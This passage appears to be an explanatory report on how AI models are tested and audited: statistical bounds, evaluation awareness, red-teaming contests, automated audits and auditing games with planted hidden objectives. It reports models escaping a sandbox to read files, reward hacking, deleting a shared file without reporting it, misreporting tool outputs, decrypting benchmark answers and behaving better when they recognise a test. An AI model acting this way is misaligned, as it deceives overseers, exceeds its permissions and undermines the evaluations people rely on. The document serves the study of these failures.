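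Anthropic lists similar gaps in its audit of Mythos 5.1. Most sessions are in English, few involve very long tasks, and another model has to simulate any AI systems working alongside Mythos. The company also admits that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught several recent incidents. In one of thousands of trials at a partner organisation, the model could send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the sealed-off part of a computer where the test took place, and used it to fetch files it should not have been able to read.

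The model fine-tuned on poisonous fish recipes, which misbehaved when a user mentioned a fishing trip, is an extreme example. A tester who never mentioned fishing could have collected any number of clean results.

### When several tests are really one

A set of 3,000 questions may contain far fewer than 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose it consists of 300 documents with ten questions about each. A model that misunderstands a document may get all ten wrong. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

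$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions in each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always pass or fail together. With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 questions give about as much information as 545 independent questions. If the model scores 90%, the 95% margin of error grows from ±1.1 to ±2.5 percentage points.

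If a test produces no failures, the tester cannot estimate $\rho$ from the results. The cautious choice is then to count documents instead of questions, which raises the upper bound from 0.1% to 1%. Anthropic's 4,100 audit sessions came from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, so counting descriptions instead of sessions would raise the bound for a behaviour that never appeared from about 0.07% to 0.14%.

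### When the grader is wrong

The tests also depend on a grader, often another language model, to mark each output as a pass or a fail. If the grader detects only a share $s$ of the failures, the bound on the failure rate rises from $3/n$ to $3/(sn)$. With a grader that detects 60% of failures, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.17% instead of 0.1%. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, clean results put no bound on how often it occurs.

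People who check the grader can make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a tempting way to cheat. In most of the tasks, the model hardly ever cheated. In the few runs where the grader reported cheating, the model's description of its work made the reports look like errors. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right. The numbers the model claimed to use were slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

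### When the same test gives different results

The same model can give different outputs for the same input and settings. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, in an account of work the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025.

The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a chip keeps about seven digits of each result and has to calculate 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000. If it adds first, the 1 disappears in rounding and the answer is 0, but if it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies changing server load, which changes the batch size, as the primary cause of differing outputs. A rounding difference can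 decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the program picks, and the rest of the text then continues from that token.

Thinking Machines released code that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch size, which makes all the outputs match. Morph estimates that this takes roughly 34% more computing. Commercial chatbots usually pick tokens at random, so their answers would vary even without rounding errors.

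A prompt to a language model therefore has a probability of failure instead of a fixed result. The loan rule treats an applicant on the boundary the same way every time, so one test is enough. But if a developer tries to fix a chatbot's bad answer and then repeats the prompt 100 times without a failure, the prompt could still fail up to 3% of the time.

### Checking for changes that shouldn't matter

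Testers can get more evidence from a test by running it again with a small change to the input. In this method, called metamorphic testing, the change should either leave the result the same or affect it in a known way. For example, a chatbot that assesses loans should give the same decision if the applicant's name changes, or if the income and the repayment are both in pence instead of pounds. The tester compares the outputs and doesn't need to know the right decision. Pei and colleagues' darkened photograph of a road is another example, because a car should steer the same way when the picture is slightly darker.

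To check its models' grading, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to score transcripts of bad behaviour, sometimes telling it that Claude had written them and sometimes that another company's model had. Mythos was more lenient when told that Claude had written them, but only by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, a bias too small to detect from any single grade.

However, this method can't find an error that is the same in both versions. The faulty loan rule refuses an applicant with an income of exactly three times the repayment, and it still refuses if we multiply both amounts by 100. The two decisions agree, so the rule passes the test.

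### Replaying real conversations

To make tests more like real use, developers can take a real conversation, delete the model's last answer and have a new model write another. But the earlier answers still come from the old model, a weakness that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) examined in *EvalDetectBench*. They had six models rate how much real conversations looked like tests. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in the ratings. Replacing as many as nine of the last messages did not remove the effect.

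Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly in its audit, partly because one model's transcripts differ from what the next model would produce. Replaying old sessions also covers only what people have already asked, and people may use a more capable model for jobs that nobody gave the old one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester can also run each prompt many times, or calculate the probability of a bad answer from the model's token probabilities. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly pass a single test, but its failure probability is still informative. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt in a far larger set will be.

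If $p$ is the probability that a prompt produces the bad behaviour, they convert it into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. If only one prompt in $n$ scores above $\psi_n$, then

$$\psi_n = \alpha + \beta\ln n \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

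The researchers find $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of $n$.

Suppose we test 1,000 prompts. The riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability $10^{-4}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability $10^{-3}$, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. It would be 2.25 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a failure rate of 0.6%, and about 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000, a failure rate of 2.1%. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures.

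The total risk of failure can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to fail. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and each is used once, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Some errors must have been much larger, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

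Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective prompt would work in more than half of attempts. The team also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different system prompts. The method's forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

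These results are useful to a developer who would otherwise see only passed tests. But the experiments extended the line by a factor of 1,000 at most, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their prompts when their first attempts fail. Finally, it requires risk to rise gradually from safe prompts to dangerous ones. With a hidden trigger, risk may jump from almost zero to almost one, so ordinary prompts show no trend to extend.

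### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently than it does in use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use.

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Another model usually does the counting. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" but gives confident ones a higher score.

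Such counts are a lower limit because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models directly about 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a test suite or a live service. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

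This measure is closer to an upper limit, since a model may not consider the question unless someone asks. It also depends on the wording, and questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's score by up to 0.08. And it assumes the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

Researchers with white-box access can check a model's activations for signs that it has recognized a test, even when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple detector could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined.

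### What the system cards report

Nolan (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. According to Li and colleagues, the rate at which it said so rose from 20% to 80% over its training. The system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left out the full results of tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic explained that it had recognised all three scenarios as tests, so the company did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more than earlier models did, but that this awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour.

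The latest figures combine awareness of being tested with its effects. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI investigator examined the model's internal states in transcripts from Anthropic's audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

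| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The commentator objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results. The percentages may also be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

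OpenAI tracks a broader category that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight from outside the situation it is in. For example, a model might consider how its program will be graded without suspecting a safety test. Such reasoning is common in training. Anthropic found that, at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model mentioned a grader in most long programming tasks, even when the prompt didn't refer to one. In training on safety and honesty, the rate was around 5% by the end. OpenAI warns that models may stop writing this reasoning in a readable form, and the counts would then fall even if models recognized tests or grading more often.

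### What models do when they recognise a test

Some models behave better when they are told they are being tested. In an experiment by peralice, one sentence at the start of a prompt told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative", but the effect on the newer model was large.

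Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. While examining an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model complied with a request even though its internal states indicated that it regarded the situation as fake and the request as a test of whether it would refuse. Such a test could overstate the danger if the model would have refused a request it believed was real.

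This problem also affects tests of ability. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, so a correct answer in those cases was not evidence of skill at searching.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. This fits the results for the two Fable models, since only the newer one changed its behaviour much when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. A tester therefore can't assume that a result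 from one model holds for the next.

Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the model then behaved as it did with real users. This is a fair check of the technique because the team had trained the difference into the model and knew how it should behave without it.

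Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate rose from 0% to about 8% when Anthropic suppressed its recognition of tests. This result is harder to interpret. It shows that the original 0% depended on the model's internal state. But changing activations can have side effects, and nobody knew how often the model misbehaved in real use, so the 8% isn't an estimate of that rate.

### Why more tests don't solve the problem

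Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests and never fails those. On the other tests, and in real use, it fails at rate $p$. It then passes a random test with probability $1-(1-r)p$, and the upper bound from $n$ clean tests becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.1% if it recognises none of them as tests, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, there is no bound, however many tests it passes.

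Even this formula overstates how much a clean result shows, because it assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample. The scenarios Haiku 4.5 recognised involved blackmail and murder, where a failure would matter most. Elaborate emergencies tend to look artificial, so the tests a model mistakes for real use may be mostly routine.

Developers can try to train a model to behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, and Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution. If the training works, recognition doesn't distort the results and the original bound applies again. But the developer has to test whether the training worked, and the model may recognise those tests too. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

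## Searching for hidden faults

Random tests rarely hit the few inputs that make a model fail badly, so developers also search for them, using each result to help decide what to try next. This can take far fewer tries than random guessing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess at a hidden three-token trigger has one chance in $10^{15}$ of being right. But if the model's answers become slightly odd when the first token is right, and odder when the second is right too, the tester can find the tokens one at a time in at most 300,000 tries.

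If two correct tokens have no visible effect without the third, the shortcut no longer works and searching is no better than guessing. Unlike random sampling, a search also can't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the tester picks inputs that look likely to cause trouble.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. The AI security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. One set of results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 26 models. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 157,308 of these, or 2.8%, succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants got a model to break its rules.

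In a contest in November 2026, the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, gave way in 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. A rate of 0.3% sounds safe, but an attacker needs only one success. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.95$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures. That usually makes a persistent attacker more dangerous than the formula suggests.

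### One cycle of an automated audit

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one model audit another. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for such audits. A researcher describes a suspicion in a few sentences of plain English. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays every role except that of the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 such descriptions on 14 models.

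Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that illustrates each step. The hypothesis was that the model sometimes misreports what its tools return. In the scenario, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 told the user 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

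An auditor can then ask the model what the tool returned, repeat the scene with a different wrong answer, or go back a few turns and try another wording. This multi-turn probing often matters more than the opening message, because many failures appear only after a model has committed to something.

The judge then reads the whole transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception. Finally, a human researcher reads the transcripts with the worst scores and decides whether each shows a real fault or a flaw in the scenario. The arithmetic case shows why this check is needed. The model gave the right answer, and its system prompt included both a statement that users couldn't see tool outputs and an instruction to report results accurately. A judge could reasonably call the answer deceptive, or conclude that the model had relied on its own arithmetic instead of a broken tool. The researcher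 uses the decision to form the next hypothesis, and the cycle starts again.

Petri's second version, released in January 2026, tries to filter out scenarios that a model would easily recognise as artificial. The audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 added evidence from the model's activations, which a judge scored from 1 to 10. As cheema explains, a score between 2 and 5 means the evidence for some internal state is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does.

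### How judges err

A judge can flag a harmless transcript or pass a bad one, and human checking mostly corrects the first kind of error. Suppose 40 of 4,000 transcripts contain a fault, and the judge flags 30 of those 40 along with 80 harmless ones. A person who reads all 110 flagged transcripts can throw out the 80 false alarms, but the other 10 faulty transcripts are among the 3,890 that nobody reads.

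Government testers have run into this problem when looking for cheating in their own tests. NIST had people confirm every successful case of cheating that its transcript-reading tool flagged, but warns that the tool may have missed others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much cheating the monitor misses. AISI still treats its published rates of cheating as lower limits.

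The number missed can be large. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 records separately. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. Kouremetis contrasts this with two earlier audits, one by NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Some of the gap must have causes other than missed cheating, since the audits covered different models and NIST's figure includes failed runs. But a developer who relied on the earlier figures would have seriously overestimated what the models could do, because they passed 41.5% of the exercises on average and solved only 26.1% honestly.

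Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The strictest prompt, which included a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter wording.

### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of the same fault, which researchers call reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. The table gives the average share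 of runs with cheating for nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

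The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Differences near the top are less certain, because the 95% range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The rates also depend on the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test, but when peralice ran them on a different set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, still in development, their cheating rates were about 10% and 30%. Most of Fable's cheating came from two environments, and a tester who left those out would have measured almost none. Fable 5.2 also cheats much less when a prompt mentions a benchmark, so a low score may be partly due to the model recognising the test.

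Outside testing of this kind is still rare, since developers produce most of the published safety results about their own models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. According to Faisal, the company funds the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but AI developers also pay it for private evaluations.

### Reading activations as a model runs

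A transcript shows what a model did but often not why, as with the rigged tool, so researchers also examine the activations the model produced while writing its answer. One of the simplest methods, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the arithmetic that the model normally uses only at the end, to turn its last list of numbers into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words.

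But the remaining layers would have changed the activation before it reached the end. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, accounts for this. It uses the average slopes of those layers to estimate how a small change in the activation would shift the words the model goes on to produce.

Single words can't express a thought such as "the user probably speaks Russian but has written in English". Researchers have therefore trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about an activation in full sentences. These oracles are convenient, but the question can suggest the answer. Someone who asks whether a model thought its user spoke Russian may get a confident yes based more on the question than on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' test scores by about ten percentage points.

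### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a question, called a natural language autoencoder. It turns an activation into a short text, then produces an approximation of the activation from that text alone. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its middle stage is English sentences instead of a list of feature strengths.

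The method uses three copies of one language model. The target is the model under study, and its parameters stay fixed. The other two copies learn their jobs together, in a loop:

1. The target reads some text. The program copies the activation at one token from one layer, usually past the middle of the network, and scales it to a length of 1. Call this list of numbers $h$.
2. The second copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the program replaces the placeholder's numbers with $h$. The verbalizer then writes a description, $z$, of fewer than 500 tokens.
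3. The third copy, the activation reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers, $\hat{h}$.
4. The program measures the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the two lists:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

5. Both copies are adjusted to lower this error, and the loop repeats with a new activation.

The two copies need different kinds of training. Ordinary gradient descent works for the reconstructor because the program can calculate how each parameter affects the error. The verbalizer's output is text, and a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the program uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

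For example, suppose $h$ has only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8. From the description "a verse about a hungry rabbit", the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6), for an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. From "a legal contract" it produces (1, 0), for an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first description and moves the reconstructor's output for that description closer to (0.6, 0.8).

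An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin with ordinary fine-tuning. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts and guess which features a language model would be using where each text stops, then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations. After fine-tuning, the descriptions account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%.

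### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The formula for $L$ does not measure whether a description is true. Suppose the verbalizer adds the false statement "an earlier line mentions a white jacket" to its description of the rabbit poem. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore such details, the result is still (0.8, 0.6) and the error is still 0.08. A real description of Opus 4.6's activations included a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text.

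A false statement can even help the reconstructor. In one test, the target read about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The name probably helped the reconstructor produce numbers typical of Korean history. When the researchers deleted statements from descriptions one at a time, removing a true one increased the error more on average than removing a false one. But false statements on a related subject helped more than false statements on unrelated subjects, and the results for individual statements were too noisy to show which ones were true.

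The two copies could also develop a private code, for example by using the order of the sentences to carry information that a human reader doesn't notice. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A harder problem is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, may infer a plausible thought from a few clues in the activation and describe it as though the target had represented it. Its early training on another model's guesses could encourage this. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the target was thinking. They rely more on broad themes than on details, and on claims that recur across neighbouring tokens,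 because these kinds of claims were more often true when checked against the text.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 finished the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit, though the model hadn't yet written the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with the related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses made little sense. Even so, the result is evidence that the description captured something the model was using, which a low reconstruction error alone can't show.

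### What the tool found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When the researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

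The model seemed to be looking for the user's "real" native language, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples. This result is the audit's best reason to trust the tool, because the training data independently confirmed the explanation and nobody had planted the fault.

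The tool also helped with the rigged calculator. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator, and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model drew on both answers but more strongly on its own. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict without planning to deceive.

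The audit also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during programming and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of programming ability, compared with under 1% in real conversations. These figures are useful for comparing tests but aren't reliable as absolute rates. They come from only 50 random tokens per transcript, and on the blackmail test this method detected recognition less often than the model openly stated it.

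The compute required limits how much an auditor can read this way. The tool generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million generated tokens.

### Auditing games

To find out whether an audit works, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model, and auditors then try to find it without being told what it is.

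Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to discover that dozens of strange habits served one objective, pleasing the grader even where the grader was wrong.

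Three of the four teams had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the motive. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. This is weak evidence for white-box access, because only one team failed and it also lacked the training data. Later work suggests that the data mattered a lot. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, it succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that the successful autoencoder was mostly an elaborate way of searching the data for incriminating passages.

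Their own benchmark used the same target but trained the reading tools only on general text. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and, in some runs, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. Typically, a successful auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer, and then found a description of the target's activations that mentioned known biases in reward models.

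When agents had no access to the training data, those with the natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, and those without this tool found it in less than 3%. The tool didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits, and the sparse autoencoder made no reliable difference.

The agents did very well when they could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. They did worse when they also had the data from the later stages, because they assumed the fault came from those stages and mostly searched there.

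*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test that uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. All of them deny the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator did best with black-box tools, particularly those that used other models to write many varied prompts for the target. Tools that read activations sometimes helped. But some tools that seemed effective when researchers tested them separately helped the investigator little, because it also had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results.

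Shone and Dunlap's neuron comparisons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but the comparisons require a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

### A blinded test by queries alone

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a game with models that predict what will happen to stroke patients. They trained eight models on records from a real trial, using 25 facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure. They then made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk at some cut-off.

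GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit data for any made-up patient and see the model's prediction, but it had no access to the parameters. The researchers prompted it to look for problems in general, without mentioning planted flaws. They set the scoring rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The 95% interval is wide, from 80% to 99%, because the runs came from only 24 flawed models. A program the researchers wrote with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 models.

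Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed the check, while the researchers had expected no more than 10%. Most of the rejected reports described something real in the model that was too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports had no basis in the model. Each audit contained about 11 checkable reports, so a hospital that received an audit would probably find the serious flaw in it, but would have to check every item to identify it.

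In six extra runs on two neural networks, Astra could use the parameters as well as queries. The formulas it wrote to imitate the networks accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone, so the parameters barely helped it describe these networks. The runs did not test whether parameters would help Astra find a fault, because neither network had a planted flaw.

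### Whether white-box access helps

The most widely cited case for letting auditors see inside a model comes from Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send messages finds only the failures those messages provoke. With access to the parameters, activations and gradients, an auditor can search more widely and investigate what causes a fault. Gradients are especially useful for searching. To find the three-token trigger, a black-box tester has to try each token and see whether the answers become odder, while a tester with gradients can estimate the effect of every possible replacement in one backward pass.

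Casper and colleagues didn't provide a procedure for such an audit, and Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, set out to supply one for bias. The usual black-box test changes "he" to "she" in an application and compares the decisions. A model can pass this test and still be biased, because it may infer gender from a job or a hobby. Cyberey and colleagues instead find the direction in the activations that represents gender, $v$, and change the model's position along it:

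$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the activation for one application. The term $\rho\,\hat{v}$ is the part of $h$ along the gender direction, so subtracting it makes the application neutral. The auditor then adds gender back in amounts $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. If the model approves a loan with 70% probability at one end and 55% at the other, its decision depends on gender, even though the words of the application stayed the same.

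The researchers tried this on simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They consistently found a substantial dependence on protected characteristics, including where the usual test showed little or none.

The method may push the model into internal states that no real application would produce, so the bias it measures might never affect anyone. Cyberey and colleagues answer this objection partly by showing that the method hardly disturbs other relevant information. They also ran a different black-box test, which changed the applications in another way and revealed bias that the usual test had missed. That makes their warning more believable, but it also means that a better set of queries could expose the fault. White-box access was most valuable here for showing that the first set of queries was poor.

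The other results fit this reading reasonably well. Queries were enough for the stroke models, which have 25 inputs with known meanings, and for the small simulated networks in Liu and Yang's earlier study. They also worked best in *AuditBench*, where varied prompts could draw out the hidden behaviour. Activations helped more when the auditor had already seen the strange behaviour and needed to find its cause, as with the Russian replies and the chocolate recipes. No experiment has yet shown that an auditor with full access to a large model can reliably find a fault that gives no outward sign, although white-box access should help most with such faults.

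A developer can give an auditor training data as well as the model's parameters. In the game with the invented Oxford study, a simple text search of the right training data worked better than every tool for reading activations. An outside auditor who had to choose between the two might do better to ask for the data.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Auditors in these games know, or can guess, that the model has a hidden fault, so they keep looking until they find it. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether another week of searching would be worthwhile.

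Planting a fault can also leave clues that a fault arising by accident in training wouldn't. Marks and colleagues taught their model about its biases from documents, and the natural language autoencoder's output sometimes named the Oxford study. *AuditBench* supports this concern, because models taught a behaviour through documents describing it were easier to audit than those taught through examples.

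Researchers may also know where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read their target at a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for biases in reward models. When they read a later layer, their tool's output mentioned individual habits but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also extended the marking rules from Bricken's benchmark to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems fair but favours tools that provide it.

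Planted faults also tend to be large. In the stroke study, a planted subgroup flaw led to a predicted risk of 27% when the true risk was 50%, and it affected 6% to 13% of patients. Most of the natural irregularities that Astra reported were much smaller, and a typical one would change a risk of 50% to about 54%.

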